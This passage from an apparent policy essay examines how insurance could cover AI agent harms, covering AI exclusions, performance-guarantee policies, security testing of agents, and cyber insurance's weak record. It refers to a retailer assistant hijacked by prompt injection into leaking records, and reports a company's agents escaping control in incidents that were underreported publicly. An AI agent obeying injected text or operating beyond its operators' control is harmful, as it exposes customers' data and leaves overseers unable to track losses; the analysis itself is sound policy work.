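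Insurance also creates moral hazard, which insurers usually limit by leaving part of each loss with the customer.

Insurance depends on somebody being liable. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies that do not expect to pay for harm to others have no reason to insure against it. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because premiums would reflect only the harm that companies have to pay for.

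### AI exclusions and AI policies

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Optional exclusions apply only to policies that include them, so a company has to check whether its own policy does.

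The exclusions would probably make little difference to the retailer's coverage for the leak, because general liability policies often exclude data breaches already. The retailer would turn to its cyber insurance, which typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending claims. The insurer could still dispute the claim if the policy requires "unauthorised access", since the assistant had permission to read the records and send e-mail. A buyer would benefit from asking the insurer in advance whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access.

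Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than its supplier guaranteed. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a similar product in 2025 with the backing of insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a system at the outset, and the policy pays if the system later falls short of that standard and causes a loss. This kind of cover suits a chatbot whose answers become less accurate, but it suits a hijacked assistant less well because the assistant may have handled every other return perfectly.

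The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, links insurance more closely to security. It has written a standard for AI agents that includes tests of how they respond to attacks, and it uses the results in arranging insurance. A supplier that passes can show customers the results, and the insurer loses money if the tests are too lenient. The approach is promising but too new for claims data to show whether certified agents suffer fewer losses.

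### What cyber insurance achieved

The much longer record of cyber insurance is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that over more than two decades insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks. People had made the same case for cyber insurance, that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them.

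One explanation for the failure is poor data. Apart from breaches of personal data, companies rarely had to report incidents, so insurers did not know how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment. As a result, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

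Insurers also struggled to judge individual customers. They relied on long questionnaires, in which they might ask whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. A more thorough inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, as with the two retailers who pay the same. Even after an attack, insurers did not always learn which precautions had failed, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred to keep that out of the record in case somebody sued.

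Most of these problems look worse for AI agents. An insurer could ask in a questionnaire whether a retailer limits its assistant's access, but the answer changes whenever someone connects a new tool. The retailer may not know what its supplier's harness does. If an agent leaves no clear trace of an attack, neither the retailer nor its insurer will learn much from the claim.

Many customers could suffer the same attack at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 2% chance of a $250,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 20 claims costing $5 million in total, and reserves of $10 million would almost always be enough. If all 1,000 retailers use the same assistant and one malicious text works on every copy, the average loss is still $5 million a year, but the insurer faces a 2% chance of losing $250 million. It would have to charge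 far more, limit its cover or refuse to insure them. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers have been cautious for this reason, and only a few companies supply the models behind most AI products.

Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence does not show that liability is useless. It comes from the history of one industry and does not compare similar companies with and without insurance. Many insurers also came to require basic protections, such as a second step at login. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, because these are frequent and hard to hide. Their argument is mainly about companies that pass their liability to an insurer. A large model developer that pays its own claims, or expects an insurer to cover only part of them, still has a direct reason to prevent losses.

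Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory reporting, which would give insurers and regulators information they could use. OpenAI's record illustrates the need. When California sued, the company had publicly disclosed 27 occasions on which it lost control of its agents but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. An insurer that set its premium from the public figure would have counted about a third of the incidents.
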